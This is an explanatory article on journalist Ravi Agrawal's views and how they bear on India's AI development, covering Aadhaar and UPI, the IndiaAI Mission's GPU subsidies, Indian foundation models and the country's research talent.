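# Ravi Agrawal on India's place in AI development and global AI governance

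## Who Ravi Agrawal is and what he has said about AI

Ravi Agrawal (born 1982) is a journalist who edits *Foreign Policy*, an American magazine about international affairs, and hosts its interview programme, FP Live. He grew up in India and later ran CNN's New Delhi bureau. He has written about how Indians adopt new technology and how Indian governments deal with more powerful countries, and both subjects are relevant to India's place in artificial intelligence. But he has no known essay or talk devoted to AI in India. His comments on AI in general are brief, and the main one dates from 2023. Applying his thinking to Indian AI therefore requires inference, as well as care to separate his own ideas from others attributed to him.

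### From Calcutta to *Foreign Policy*

Agrawal was born in London, went to school in Calcutta (now Kolkata) and then went to Harvard. He joined CNN International in 2006, and from 2011 to 2014 he was senior producer of *Fareed Zakaria GPS*, the network's Sunday programme on world affairs. He then moved to New Delhi, where he was bureau chief until 2017 and reported on economics, foreign policy and the day's news. *India Connected*, his book about how smartphones changed Indian life, came out in 2018.

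In April of that year he joined *Foreign Policy* as managing editor. He became editor in chief in November 2020 and started FP Live, a video show and podcast, in 2022. He also moderates panels at Davos, the Munich Security Conference and the Doha Forum, and he has sat on two World Economic Forum councils, one on India and one on geopolitics. None of these jobs was in computing or AI policy. He saw an earlier technology spread through India first-hand and has spent years questioning the people who make foreign policy. That experience prepares him well to ask who will use AI in India and on whose terms, but it gives him no special authority on whether Indian engineers could train a first-rate model.

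### News that matters without Washington

Agrawal described his editing rule to the journalist Maurice Oniang'o in CJR's *Insider Outsider* (2026), an interview that the Columbia Journalism Review, an American magazine about the press, ran on August 12. He said that a story that matters in another part of the world "is important in and of itself." His example was a war between India and Pakistan. Both are among the six most populous countries, so a war between them is worth an article even if the article doesn't explain why Washington should care.

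The rule also suits the magazine's business, because about half of its subscribers live outside the United States, many of them in India and other countries with large English-speaking readerships. Agrawal has added newsletters on several regions. He told CJR that he wants contributors who live in the places they cover, and that he cares less about their politics than about whether they write from expertise, experience or deep study.

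Foreign Policy's list of FP Live episodes gives a fair idea of how far this extends to his coverage of India. In May 2025, when India fired missiles into Pakistan after a terrorist attack, he devoted an episode to whether the two would go to war. That summer he asked Shivshankar Menon, a former Indian national security adviser, how New Delhi sees a changing world, and in September he interviewed Nirupama Rao, a former Indian foreign secretary. Those two episodes were titled "How India Is Navigating the Trump Era" and "Is Trump Making India Turn Away From the United States?", so a strict reader of the rule could object that they bring the attention back to the American president. Agrawal seems to use events in Washington as the occasion for an episode and then ask an Indian for the analysis.

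He applied similar thinking to the war in Iran that began in February 2026, starting with the people harmed by a decision others made. He told CJR that some of the people worst affected were in Asia and the Global South (the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America). Countries such as India, Pakistan and the Philippines get most of their energy from the Gulf. The war made oil and dollars more expensive for them, and their governments had little money to offset the increases.

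AI never comes up in the interview, though the same reasoning could apply to it, since a country that makes no advanced chips has to live with the export rules of those that do. Agrawal had an easy opening to mention AI when Oniang'o asked him, in the summer of 2026, what the next generation of foreign correspondents would need to understand. He named the growing physical danger of the job and the need to distrust every government's version of events. The closest he came to discussing technology was saying that *Foreign Policy* would rather have paying readers than traffic that depends on big tech companies' algorithms.

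### Telling his views from other people's

Four kinds of evidence bear on what Agrawal thinks, and they deserve different amounts of trust:

- **His own claims.** He makes these in essays, in the letters that introduce print issues, and in a short comment that he adds to many FP Live episodes under the name "One Thing" (more recently "Ravi's Read"). These are his views.
- **His questions to guests.** They show what he thinks his audience ought to hear about.
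- **Other authors' articles in his magazine.** They show what his editors found worth publishing.
- **Inference.** Somebody takes an argument that Agrawal made about smartphones or diplomacy and works out what it would imply for AI. The result may be a perfectly good argument, but it belongs to whoever drew it.

The October 30, 2025 episode, "Is the AI Economy a Bubble?", featured the economist Jared Bernstein, who had already argued in the *New York Times*, with Ryan Cummings, that the stock market looked like a bubble. According to Foreign Policy's summary, Bernstein came on to warn about growth and investment in the AI sector. The reading list beneath that summary includes an item with the same title and Agrawal's byline, so a person who searches for Agrawal's views on AI may well mistake the question for his opinion and conclude that he expects a crash.

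The magazine publishes Agrawal's interviews under his byline, but the headlines often express the guest's views. For example, a December 2025 item under his name is headlined "Congress Has Abdicated Its Responsibility", which are Hillary Clinton's words. In the AI episode, Bernstein expressed alarm and Agrawal asked whether it was justified. An interviewer might ask that because he shares the worry, or because he doubts it and wants to hear the strongest case for it. Agrawal's own comment that day, in the "One Thing" slot, was about the first meeting in six years between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

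The same caution applies to what his contributors write, since an editor can publish views he doesn't hold. Foreign Policy's *List of AI articles*, as it stood in autumn 2025, included a piece that accused the Trump administration of trading away America's lead by letting Nvidia sell chips to China when it should have been tightening export controls. Another, on what a chip blockade of China would cost, treated the two countries' dependence on each other as a rare source of stability. A third called for American data centres in Dubai and Riyadh, arguing that China would otherwise fill the gap. None of the fifteen headlines on the list mentions India.

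### The 2023 letter on AI

Agrawal's fullest known statement about AI in his own voice is his letter introducing Foreign Policy's Summer 2023 issue, "The Scramble for AI". ChatGPT had been out for a little over six months. He observed that the public had talked a lot about AI and jobs but much less about AI and foreign policy, and predicted that this would change.

His reason was hardware. Advanced AI needs vast amounts of compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run their models. The best chips are hard to make, and "only a handful of companies and countries have a lock on that market." Taiwan, he wrote, produces nearly 90 percent of the world's high-end chips, which is part of why the dispute between Washington and Beijing over the island is so hard to settle. He thought semiconductors were already shaping wars, cyberattacks and alliances, and that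 the scramble for AI had been changing the balance of global power for some time.

The letter's argument is that AI depends on chips and a few players control the chips, so the contest over AI is also a contest over power between states. This holds best for frontier models, those among the most capable at a given time, because training them takes the most hardware. It applies less to everyday uses of AI, since a hospital or a bank can run a small model, or rent a large one, without owning a chip factory. The argument involves the United States, China and Taiwan, but the letter doesn't explain where a country like India fits, with a huge number of potential users and no place among the leading chipmakers.

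Much of the letter introduces other people's essays, so it is easy to mistake the contributors' views for Agrawal's. Paul Scharre, of the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, wrote the lead essay. He compared the race for AI to the nuclear race, expected a sprint for the materials that go into computing hardware, and foresaw a world of haves and have-nots. That last phrase appears in Agrawal's letter as part of his summary of Scharre. Agrawal praised the essay warmly, though an editor's letter is also meant to promote the issue.

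Not all the other contributors agreed with Scharre. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Matt Sheehan, both of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubted that "who is ahead?" was the right question. They wanted American officials, in dealing with China, to think about how to make catastrophic AI accidents less likely. Alondra Nelson, a former science and technology official in the Biden administration, argued that real-world rules should also apply online. Agrawal wrote a few friendly lines about each position and did not choose between them.

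Agrawal came closest to a view on governance when writing about war. Stanley McChrystal, the retired general who led American forces in Afghanistan, and the AI specialist Anshu Roy had described systems that use huge amounts of data to predict what will happen on a battlefield. Agrawal pointed out that such systems were already in use, and wrote that the question was how to make sure AI is used in war planning "the right way and ..." That is a weak position because few people would disagree with it. He did not name the right actors or propose who should pick them.

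### AI on his programme and his panels

He returned to the subject that summer in a live conversation with Scharre. In its announcement, *What AI Means for Global Power*, Foreign Policy promised questions about who would win the AI race, what it would mean for mining, and how it would affect trade and sanctions. On governance, Scharre said states should control access to AI at the hardware level, much as they had managed the spread of nuclear weapons. This proposal follows naturally from the account of chips in Agrawal's letter, but it is Scharre's, and someone could agree with the whole letter and still oppose hardware controls.

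In August 2023 Foreign Policy let subscribers question Agrawal, who normally asks the questions as host. One subscriber asked whether generative AI (which produces text, images and sound on request) and deepfakes (convincing fabrications of real people) would become a significant risk for democracies. The magazine printed the question but left Agrawal's answer to the recording, so the written account doesn't show whether he was optimistic or alarmed. In the same session, the magazine's executive editor, Amelia Lester, asked him a separate question about India, on relations between Joe Biden and Narendra Modi.

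The interest in hardware continued. In June 2025, while American and Chinese negotiators were arguing over exports of rare earths, FP Live ran an episode called "Can China Catch Up on AI?" According to Foreign Policy's summary, it covered who was winning and who was best placed to control the supply chains behind the top chips, much the same ground as the 2023 letter. A little earlier, Mara Karlin, a former Pentagon official, had come on the show to discuss drones and how AI and other advances are changing war. Including the Bernstein interview, two of the roughly eighty episodes between April 2025 and June 2026 were about AI and one was partly about it. About four were on India, and no episode title combined India and AI.

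His conference work adds little on AI. At Davos in January 2026 he moderated a panel on the geopolitics of materials, whose members included Saudi Arabia's minister of industry and mineral resources and Jack Hidary of the technology company SandboxAQ. At Munich the next month his panels were about trade wars and defence. *Ravi Agrawal*, his speaker page for the American festival Aspen Ideas, describes only sessions on India's policy of nonalignment and on elections that bring autocrats to power.

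Agrawal's "One Thing" comments are the best guide to what interests him, because he picks the topic and speaks alone. Foreign Policy's listings give the subject of 28 of them between September 2025 and March 2026, and none was about AI. One was about India, Pakistan and a shift in American policy. Others dealt with Venezuela, the Gaza ceasefire, Iran's water crisis and the film *KPop Demon Hunters*.

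Agrawal had an obvious occasion to discuss India and AI in February 2026, when New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. FP Live released seven episodes that month, none of them mainly about the summit. Two covered a possible American attack on Iran, and the others covered the Greek prime minister, trade wars, the Pentagon's defence strategy, nuclear proliferation and Trump's policy towards China.

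## How India came online, and its digital identity and payment systems

Agrawal's argument in *India Connected* starts with the fact that most Indians did not own a computer or a landline. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *What Happens When a Billion Indians Finally Get Online?*, a podcast interview from before India's 2019 election, he explained that most Americans had both in 2000, so they could move from dial-up to broadband, Wi-Fi and finally smartphones. In India only about 2 percent of people had a computer and 3 percent a landline, so roughly 20 million people were online. Everyone else had to wait to get online until a phone could replace both.

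An iPhone cost nearly a year's income for a typical Indian, but a local or Chinese smartphone cost $50 to $200, and poorer families saved up for one because it was also their first camera, radio and music player. Data became cheap largely because of Mukesh Ambani, Asia's richest man. Agrawal's *India's Digital Dreamer* (Foreign Policy, 2019) describes how Ambani put $35 billion into a new mobile network called Jio and gave away its data for six months. Jio had 100 million subscribers by the time it began to charge. Two large competitors had shut down or filed for bankruptcy, and Agrawal thought Ambani wanted to control a whole range of internet products and charge for them once Indians grew richer. Agrawal said on the podcast that the best thing the government did was "to largely get out of the way."

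The last barrier was language. Agrawal's book profiles Phoolwati, a woman in a Rajasthan village who teaches illiterate women to go online by speaking to a phone in their own language. The phone recognises the question and finds a video on a topic such as which crops to plant that season. More than 250 million Indians could not read, and Agrawal expected the biggest change among them.

### The forecast and the official count

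The book's jacket puts the number of Indians online at 20 million in 2000 and 465 million in 2017, and projects more than a billion by 2025, according to *Online India needs to be a country in conversation with itself* (2018), an interview with Agrawal by Aresh Shirali of the Indian magazine Open. Agrawal was more cautious on the podcast, predicting about 800 million by 2025 "and maybe even a billion."

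India's internet subscription figures seem to support the jacket's claim, but they count connections, so a person with two numbers can appear twice. The telecoms regulator counted 1,028.6 million subscriptions at the end of 2025, according to ANI's *India Internet Users Cross 1.09 Billion* (2026). By the end of September 2026 there were 1.13 billion, according to Open Magazine's *India Adds 19.37 Million Internet Subscriptions in Three Months* (2026). Having two numbers is common in India. In a talk covered by Knowledge at Wharton, Agrawal said that Indians carry two SIM cards because they don't trust either network to work every day.

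The double counting is large enough to matter. The Week's *India crosses 1.09 billion internet users, but the rural digital divide persists* (2026) gives 127 subscriptions per 100 people in urban areas and 48 per 100 in rural areas in March 2026. Together with the national totals, those ratios imply an urban population of about 514 million, with some 138 million more subscriptions than people. Without that surplus, India had at most about 955 million separate subscribers, even if every urban resident was one. The count also misses people who share someone else's phone, as Phoolwati's children do. Still, the number of Indians online in 2025 was probably closer to the figure Agrawal gave when speaking than to the one his publisher printed.

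### What the phone changed

Agrawal calls the smartphone a catalyst that speeds up changes already under way. He was hopeful about work, because about 12 million young Indians enter the workforce each year and driving, packing and delivery suit the skills many of them have. Uber had created more than half a million jobs in India within a few years. But in IndiaSpend's *I Worry What The Internet Could Unleash Around India During Election Time*, he described drivers whose monthly income fell from around 100,000 rupees to 30,000 after the algorithms changed. He called this really unfair.

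Agrawal's evidence on schooling is just as mixed. Phoolwati's children learned from YouTube in a village without a good school. But Abdul, a tutor who taught himself English with a free app, had banned phones from his classroom as a distraction.

Agrawal had expected people looking for a spouse on dating apps to care less about caste and community, but many used the filters to find partners from their own group and then compared astrological charts. He concluded that "as much as tech will change India, India will also change tech." In politics, he was struck by a television advertisement in which a young man looks up a politician's promises on his phone and exposes the politician in front of a crowd. By the time of the podcast, Agrawal described parties using social media to rally supporters and sometimes to spread false stories about their opponents.

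The second half of the book is much gloomier. Agrawal thought Indians were going through in a year or two what Americans had gone through in twenty, from chain emails to fake news, without time to become sceptical. Rumours forwarded on WhatsApp had led to lynchings, and IndiaSpend counted 33 people killed in 69 mob attacks since January 2017 over child-kidnapping rumours alone. He pointed out that such violence existed before phones. He also worried about boys whose first idea of sex came from violent pornography, young people who became anxious or depressed away from their phones, and men who controlled women's access to phones. He found it strange that India shut down the internet more often than Syria or Iraq with so little public debate about who decides and why.

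His main remedy was public education, modelled on campaigns for seat belts and against drink-driving, with help from phone companies. He gave no evidence that this would stop a rumour in a frightened village, and he and Shirali agreed that it might not achieve much.

Reviewers liked the reporting. In *Ravi Agrawal's India Connected* (2018), the novelist Amitav Ghosh, who has known Agrawal since his student days, called the book remarkable. In *Reviewing politics*, a New Statesman review, Balch (2019) also found it well researched but could not tell how Agrawal felt about the changes. Agrawal was clearer in interviews, where he was more positive than worried. Shirali complained that the book dealt too briefly with Aadhaar, the identity system, which has since become central to India's case for its place in AI.

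### Aadhaar, UPI and the data layer

Digital public infrastructure means shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange, on which governments and companies build services. India's systems are collectively called India Stack. The fullest account of its politics is *India Stack* (2025), a chapter in an academic book on financial infrastructure.

The first of these systems was Aadhaar, a twelve-digit number linked to a person's fingerprints and iris scans. The government began work on it in 2009 under Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys. By 2024 there were 1.31 billion Aadhaar cards. An Aadhaar check only verifies that a number belongs to the person presenting it. That is enough for a bank to open an account for someone with few other documents, and for a ministry to pay a subsidy directly into that account. Accounts under the government's main banking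 scheme grew from 310 million in 2018 to 460 million in 2022.

The Unified Payments Interface, or UPI, followed in 2016. It moves money instantly between accounts at different banks, and its operator is the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a nonprofit that the major banks own jointly. Suppose a woman buys vegetables for 100 rupees:

1. She opens a payment app, scans the seller's printed code, types the amount and enters a PIN. The code contains a payment address, so she never sees his account number.
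2. The app sends the request through a partner bank to NPCI's central switch, which finds out where the seller has his account.
3. NPCI asks the buyer's bank for the money. Her bank checks the PIN and her balance, and takes 100 rupees from her account.
4. NPCI instructs the seller's bank to add 100 rupees to his.
5. Both banks confirm, and both people get a message within seconds. The banks settle their debts to each other later, in batches.

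The app sends the customer's instructions to a bank and never holds the money. She can switch to another app without changing banks. Aadhaar usually matters earlier, when she opens the account.

UPI handled 24.72 billion payments worth 31.13 trillion rupees in November 2026, or about 824 million payments a day, according to IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). Most are small purchases. In the first half of the year, UPI carried 86.7 percent of India's payments by number but only 9.6 percent by value, and its average payment was 1,297 rupees, according to IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026).

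The third layer deals with data. Its rules and software let people give one institution permission to see records that another holds, so a lender, for example, can check a shopkeeper's bank statements. A related service, DigiLocker, stores official documents online.

### Agrawal on the state's systems

In *The New Idea of India*, an April 2024 Foreign Policy essay on the country under Narendra Modi, Agrawal still considered the spread of the internet the most transformative force in India. He thought the government had little to do with the boom but had "capitalized on it." He wrote that UPI accounted for three-quarters of non-cash retail transactions, and that digital banking and biometric identification had let New Delhi avoid corruption by paying subsidies directly, saving billions of dollars. He described UPI as government-run, which is slightly imprecise because banks own its operator.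 He also wrote that India had imposed more internet shutdowns than any other country over the previous decade. Such shutdowns can prevent shopkeepers from accepting digital payments.

Agrawal complained in 2018 that the two sides of the Aadhaar debate talked past each other, with activists listing its breaches without admitting its benefits and the government refusing to admit any weakness. He said there was "no shame in admitting that a system has problems" and thought officials would earn more trust by being open.

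Before UPI was widespread, Agrawal described India as a low-trust society, where 70 percent of Uber passengers paid in cash because they did not trust cards. He predicted that trust would build slowly and then suddenly. Digital payment did take off suddenly, but it is harder to say whether trust did, because people need so little of it to use UPI. A vegetable seller sees the money arrive before the customer walks away, just as he would with a banknote.

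### The claim that these systems will spread AI

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Nilekani argued that India could spread AI much as it had spread digital identity and payments. His example was an AI app that gives farmers prices and weather information (Digital Watch, *Building Population-Scale Digital Public Infrastructure for AI*, 2026). The first version took nine months to set up in the Indian state of Maharashtra. Ethiopia then did the same in three months, and the dairy cooperative Amul took three weeks to adapt the app to answer farmers' questions about their cows. The app had 2.5 million downloads. Nilekani called such reusable routes "pathways" and announced a goal of 100 by 2030, with a coalition that includes Google, the Gates Foundation, the UN Development Programme and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

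Shankar Maruwada, who moderated the session, said that the countries that invented the most in past industrial revolutions often lost to countries that were better at putting inventions to use. He gave Britain's lead over France and America's over Germany as examples. Most of the audience then raised their hands when he asked who used UPI, but very few did when he asked who understood how it worked. In Digital Watch's *Keynote by Dr. Pramod Varma* (2026), Varma, who was Aadhaar's chief architect, argued that a decade of digital investment had brought a billion people into the formal system and left India unusually well placed to spread AI.

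The falling deployment times are encouraging, but there are only three, and they come from a man promoting the method. The deployments also weren't alike. Amul is a single organisation with an established network of dairy farmers, so deploying there may have been easier than in a large state. Download counts don't show how many farmers kept using the app or whether anyone's harvest improved.

Ethiopia is the most interesting case because it has neither Aadhaar nor UPI, so the time saved there must have come from software and experience. This supports Nilekani's point about learning by doing but weakens the stronger claim that AI needs India's particular systems to spread. It also fits Diplomatist's *The India Stack Goes Global*, which says India increasingly exports designs and expertise and doesn't expect other countries to copy the whole stack.

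### How far the analogy holds

UPI spread partly because each payment is a short, standard message, and it is clear whether the money arrived. An AI system has to do new computing for every question, may work worse in one language than another, and can give a farmer bad advice that sounds plausible. According to Digital Watch's account of the session, AI also requires continuous spending on data and improvements, which many organisations are not prepared for.

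Asialink's *India's game-changing digital money model* describes UPI as free for consumers and very cheap for small merchants, because India treats payments as public infrastructure. This arrangement may not last. In December 2026 the newspaper Punjabi Jagran asked in a headline when a merchant fee would begin. If it is hard to agree on who pays for moving 100 rupees, it will be harder to agree on who pays for an AI service, because every answer uses expensive chips.

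The state's power also helped spread digital identity. Aadhaar began as a voluntary scheme and became what *India Stack* calls an "inescapable component of proof of identity." A government can get people to enrol by requiring an identity number for subsidies, but no such requirement would make a chatbot useful. The AI models India uses also come mostly from abroad, partly because India is short of compute. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI in Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI) India AI Impact Summit* (2026) records the moderator presenting the use of several global models as pragmatic.

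The analogy works best for the systems around the model. *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* (Mishra, 2026) describes a government farming assistant, Bharat-VISTAAR, that combines a farmer's identity with information on crop practices. Identity records are useful for giving advice about a particular person's field. Trevor Mundel of the Gates Foundation told the summit session that he had seen thousands of small pilots in which separate ministries each built their own version of the same thing. Shared systems are a sensible way to avoid that waste, whichever model is used with them.

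Agrawal's own reporting shows another way for AI to reach Indians. The women Phoolwati taught were already using Google's speech recognition, a form of AI, in 2018. They used it on cheap phones with cheap data and did not need Aadhaar or UPI. Agrawal does not compare this route with the public one, but his example suggests that AI could reach most Indians through private apps well before any public pathway does.

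### Exclusion, privacy and foreign apps

Critics of Aadhaar say that it keeps eligible people from getting food and money. Mila Samdub, a researcher at Yale Law School, told Hendrix (2023), in *Unpacking the Bangalore Ideology*, that introducing Aadhaar into welfare had led to many deaths from hunger. Samdub also cited a major study by the Jameel Poverty Action Lab that found a negligible effect on corruption. Defenders answer that the old system was terrible. *India Stack* quotes an estimate that only 15 percent of subsidies reached the intended people before Aadhaar, though Varma co-wrote the article it cites. Savings, which Agrawal also mentions, can't show which side is right because, as Samdub pointed out, the government spends less both when it stops a thief and when it turns away a hungry person with a valid claim. An AI service that depends on the same identity check would have the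 same failures, so it would need another way to admit people the check rejects.

The privacy dispute reached the Supreme Court, which in 2017 declared privacy a fundamental right and told the government to produce a data protection framework. Parliament passed a law in 2023. Critics say it gives the central government enormous powers and allows it to assume consent that people never explicitly gave. One reply, in CSIS's *Ten Years of UPI*, is that regulations keep sensitive data on servers inside India. Another, from the technology lawyer Rahul Matthan in Article 14's *Data Breach Is A Fact Of Life In An Increasingly Digital World*, is that breaches can be reduced but never eliminated. Nilekani also concedes the risk, but calls the rewards transformational in Business Today's *Nandan Nilekani Defends India's Digital Bet* (2025). Neither domestic servers nor better security addresses the concern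 in *India Stack* about surveillance by the Indian state itself. AI makes that concern more serious because it lets officials search and connect records that nobody had time to read before.

Mishra finds it ironic that India talks of resisting Western technology companies while the leading apps on UPI, its best-known digital system, belong to Google and to Walmart, which owns PhonePe. The government launched its own app, BHIM, partly to answer this criticism. A better reply is that the foreign companies supply the apps, which are the easiest part of UPI to replace. If Google left India, its customers would still have their bank accounts, and NPCI's switch would still connect them. In an AI service, the foreign company often supplies the model, which is the hardest part to build. India can reduce its dependence on any one company by designing services that work with several models, but if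 all the models are foreign, it will still depend on foreign companies.

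## India's talent and its shortage of computing power

Agrawal has written more about India's young jobseekers than about its engineers. He has made no known statement about India's AI researchers, the emigration of its engineers or whether the country should make its own chips.

Raghuram Rajan, an economist and former governor of India's central bank, has said more about how India should spend its money. He appeared with Agrawal in 2025 on the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Is India Under Pressure to Pick a Side?*, a podcast episode mostly about foreign policy. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Raghuram Rajan's Vision of an Indian Path to Development* (2023), Rajan and his fellow economist Rohit Lamba argued in a 2023 book that India should grow through services instead of copying China's reliance on factories. As an example, Lamba said in The Week's *'Need of the hour is intellectual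 capital factories like IIMs'* (2023) that India was spending 165 billion rupees, more than a third of the central government's education budget, on a chip plant for the American company Micron. He said the plant wasn't cutting-edge and would create a few thousand jobs at most. India's AI programme faces a similar choice between spending on hardware and spending on people.

### Software workers, users and researchers

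India has plenty of AI workers who can write software but very few who can design a frontier model. Anirudh Suri (2025), in *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie India, cites a count of more than 1.9 million people working in multinational companies' Indian centres alone. India is also the second-largest contributor to AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to a government reply to parliament covered in ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). PIB, the government's press office, puts growth in AI hiring at about 33 percent a year. But Suri says that, by most estimates, India's AI workers are mainly project managers and people who install systems others designed.

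The number of AI users is harder to estimate. One indicator is use of Bhashini, the government's translation and speech service for 22 Indian languages. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026), an opinion piece in the newspaper The Pioneer, gives a figure of about 2.5 billion requests in 2026. UPI handles that many payments in about three days. The Bhashini figure counts requests, not people, and excludes the use of foreign chatbots, but it suggests that the state's AI service is still far from being used daily like UPI.

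Among India's AI talent, researchers are scarce. Nearly all of the country's top AI researchers went abroad in 2019, while almost 20 percent stayed in 2022, according to a tracker that Suri cites, though the latter figure is now four years old. Suri blames the departures on a lack of well-funded places to work. India spends about 0.6 percent of its GDP on research of all kinds, while countries known for innovation typically spend 3 to 4 percent. It ranked fourth for the number of AI papers between 2010 and 2019, but only fifteenth for citations.

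American visa policy may keep more of India's talent at home. Indians hold over 70 percent of H-1B visas, the main American permit for skilled workers, and the White House now charges $100,000 for new applications. Kapoor and Saad, who write on Indian competitiveness, warn that keeping people at home won't solve India's AI problems by itself. Engineers who stay may not work for Indian companies. In 2024 the AI Now Institute, an American research group, found that a fifth of the world's chip designers worked in India, almost all of them for foreign companies such as Intel and Nvidia.

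### What AI is doing to software jobs

India's software companies have traditionally earned more by assigning more people to a client's systems. If AI lets one engineer do the work of two, the client will eventually want to pay for only one. Some investors therefore call India the first country to be "shorted by AI", meaning that they are betting against it.

The figures so far are much milder than the phrase suggests. India's software industry lost a net 1,427 jobs in the last quarter of 2025, according to industry data cited in *Can India shake off the label of being 'shorted by AI'?* (Lan, 2026). That is a tiny loss in an industry that employs millions, and Lan also reports that software exports rose 8.2 percent to $221.4 billion in the year to March 2026. He works at a Chinese government think tank and was writing in a Chinese state newspaper, so he has little reason to flatter India.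 AI could explain why employment fell while exports grew, but so could caution about hiring.

Rajan argues in Ideas in Development's *India, AI, and the future of service-led growth* that services exports may withstand AI better than critics assume, if India improves its universities and digital access. Suri is more worried about new graduates. Employers already complain that many graduates aren't ready for work, and he thinks they may be unable to compete with AI at basic coding. With so many young Indians looking for a first job, this matters more than layoffs, because companies can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone. Youth protests in 2026 have made the subject politically urgent. In *The Truth About India's Jobs Crisis*, a podcast on the economics behind the protests, Vaishnav and Mahambare (2026) discuss the link between unemployment and education and call the argument over manufacturing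 versus services futile.

The software companies could use their profits to develop their own AI products, but they have put little into research. The five largest firms had nearly $13 billion in free cash in 2023-24. Gateway House, a Mumbai think tank, cites a government finding that the industry spends 0.88 percent of its sales on research.

### Why compute limits what a country can train

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned) on 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

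6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. One chip would need about 475 years to train the model, a thousand nearly six months, and ten thousand 17 days. Doubling both the model's size and the amount of text quadruples the work. Developers also run many experiments before the final training run, so a team with few chips also takes longer to learn from them.

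The chips used to train a large model also have to exchange results constantly, which requires fast connections and usually a single site. Ten thousand chips spread across a dozen data centres can't easily train one large model, though they are useful to a dozen small teams.

### What the IndiaAI Mission supplies

The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees, or $1.3 billion, over five years. The mission gets most of its computing power from companies, which bid to supply time on GPUs, the chips used for AI. The government subsidises the price for Indian startups and researchers. Digital India, the government's digital programme, advertises 38,000 GPUs at 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. At that price, the training run described above would cost about 270 million rupees, or roughly $3 million.

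The suppliers charge more than that. The lowest bids averaged about 115 rupees an hour over the first three rounds and about 140 for an H100, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The first round brought in 18,693 GPUs from ten companies, including 12,896 H100s. The government plans to add 10,000 chips.

Surprisingly, some of these chips lack customers. In October 2026 a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government is likely to encourage suppliers to sell time to foreign clients at commercial rates. In the new round it will also buy five years of computing time in advance to guarantee suppliers an income.

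Official figures for approved use also suggest that India has spare computing power. By August the mission had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU hours, according to ANI. If all 38,000 chips ran day and night, they would supply that many hours in about ten days. The count may leave out separate allocations to model developers, so actual use could be much higher. Even so, India could have more compute than its own teams can use while still being short of it by the standards of the leading AI companies.

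Jio's free mobile data attracted users quickly because anybody with a phone could watch a video. But using a thousand GPUs takes trained people, good data and money for salaries, and the subsidy supplies none of these.

### The Indian models

The mission has chosen 20 proposals for Indian models, 12 of them for large models that handle several kinds of input and eight for small language models. At least seven of the teams it backs had released something by the end of November 2026:

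| Developer | What it released | Public by |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | Language models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters | February 2026 |
| BharatGen | Param2, a 17-billion-parameter model for 22 Indian languages | February 2026 |
| Gnani.AI | Speech models | February 2026 |
| Avataar AI | A video generator | August 2026 |
| Soket AI and ZenteiQ | Models for coding, mathematics and science | November 2026 |
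| Chariot | A language model and a speech generator | November 2026 |

Sarvam's larger model is the strongest on paper. *From Proposals to Products*, a review by the Delhi think tank IMPRI, puts it roughly level with GPT-OSS-120B on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. That is a respectable result for a startup, but GPT-OSS-120B is a 2025 model that anyone can download, and OpenAI has far more capable models that it does not release for download. BharatGen, a group based at the Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay, has the most ambitious plan. The mission awarded it 9.9 billion rupees to build models of around a trillion parameters, according to The Tribune's *India's sovereign AI BharatGen secures Rs 988.6 crore under IndiaAI Mission*. The award is nearly a tenth of the mission's budget. BharatGen's Param2 is about a sixtieth of the planned size.

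Soket and ZenteiQ designed their models to run on computers with no outside connection, according to Hindustan Times' *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models* (2026). Such models are useful to an army or a bank that won't send its documents to a foreign server.

Chariot-1 is the newest and shows what a small team can do about scarce compute. The IT ministry launched it on November 26, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). It has about 11 billion parameters but uses only four billion of them on any one token, as Faisal (2026) notes in *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages*. (Sarvam and BharatGen got there before it, whatever the headline says.)

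Chariot's most interesting feature is that it maps 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto 350 shared letters. Hindi and Bengali, for example, write the sound "ka" with different letters, which a model normally has to learn separately. Software designed mainly for English also tends to split Indian words into many tokens, and every token takes computing time. Chariot's developers report up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than with OpenAI's system, and 5 to 8 percent better results in Indian languages for the same compute. They also trained three sizes of the model together, which they say was 62 percent faster than training each alone. The smallest can run on a phone.

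### Chips before data and research

Suri argued in February 2025 that India had concentrated on chips and neglected data, talent and research. The mission had set aside about 45 billion rupees for computing infrastructure and less than 10 billion for research centres. Each of the first three centres would get roughly $7 million a year, which he thought too little to attract leading scientists.

Suri argued that Indians produce enormous amounts of data, but that much of it belongs to foreign platforms or sits unused in separate government departments. Sarvam had to train partly on synthetic text, written by other AI models, because it couldn't find enough good text in Indian languages. Suri wanted the government to open its records, appoint a chief data officer and encourage several data marketplaces, with rules on consent. He doubted that a single government platform would be enough.

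The government has since acted on each complaint. It has opened AIKosh, a platform for public and anonymised data. It supports 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates in AI, according to PIB, and it has approved 58 AI centres across the country, of which 22 are under way. These steps do more to increase the number of people trained in AI than to produce top researchers. The doctoral students could matter a great deal in five years, but only if they have somewhere in India to work afterwards.

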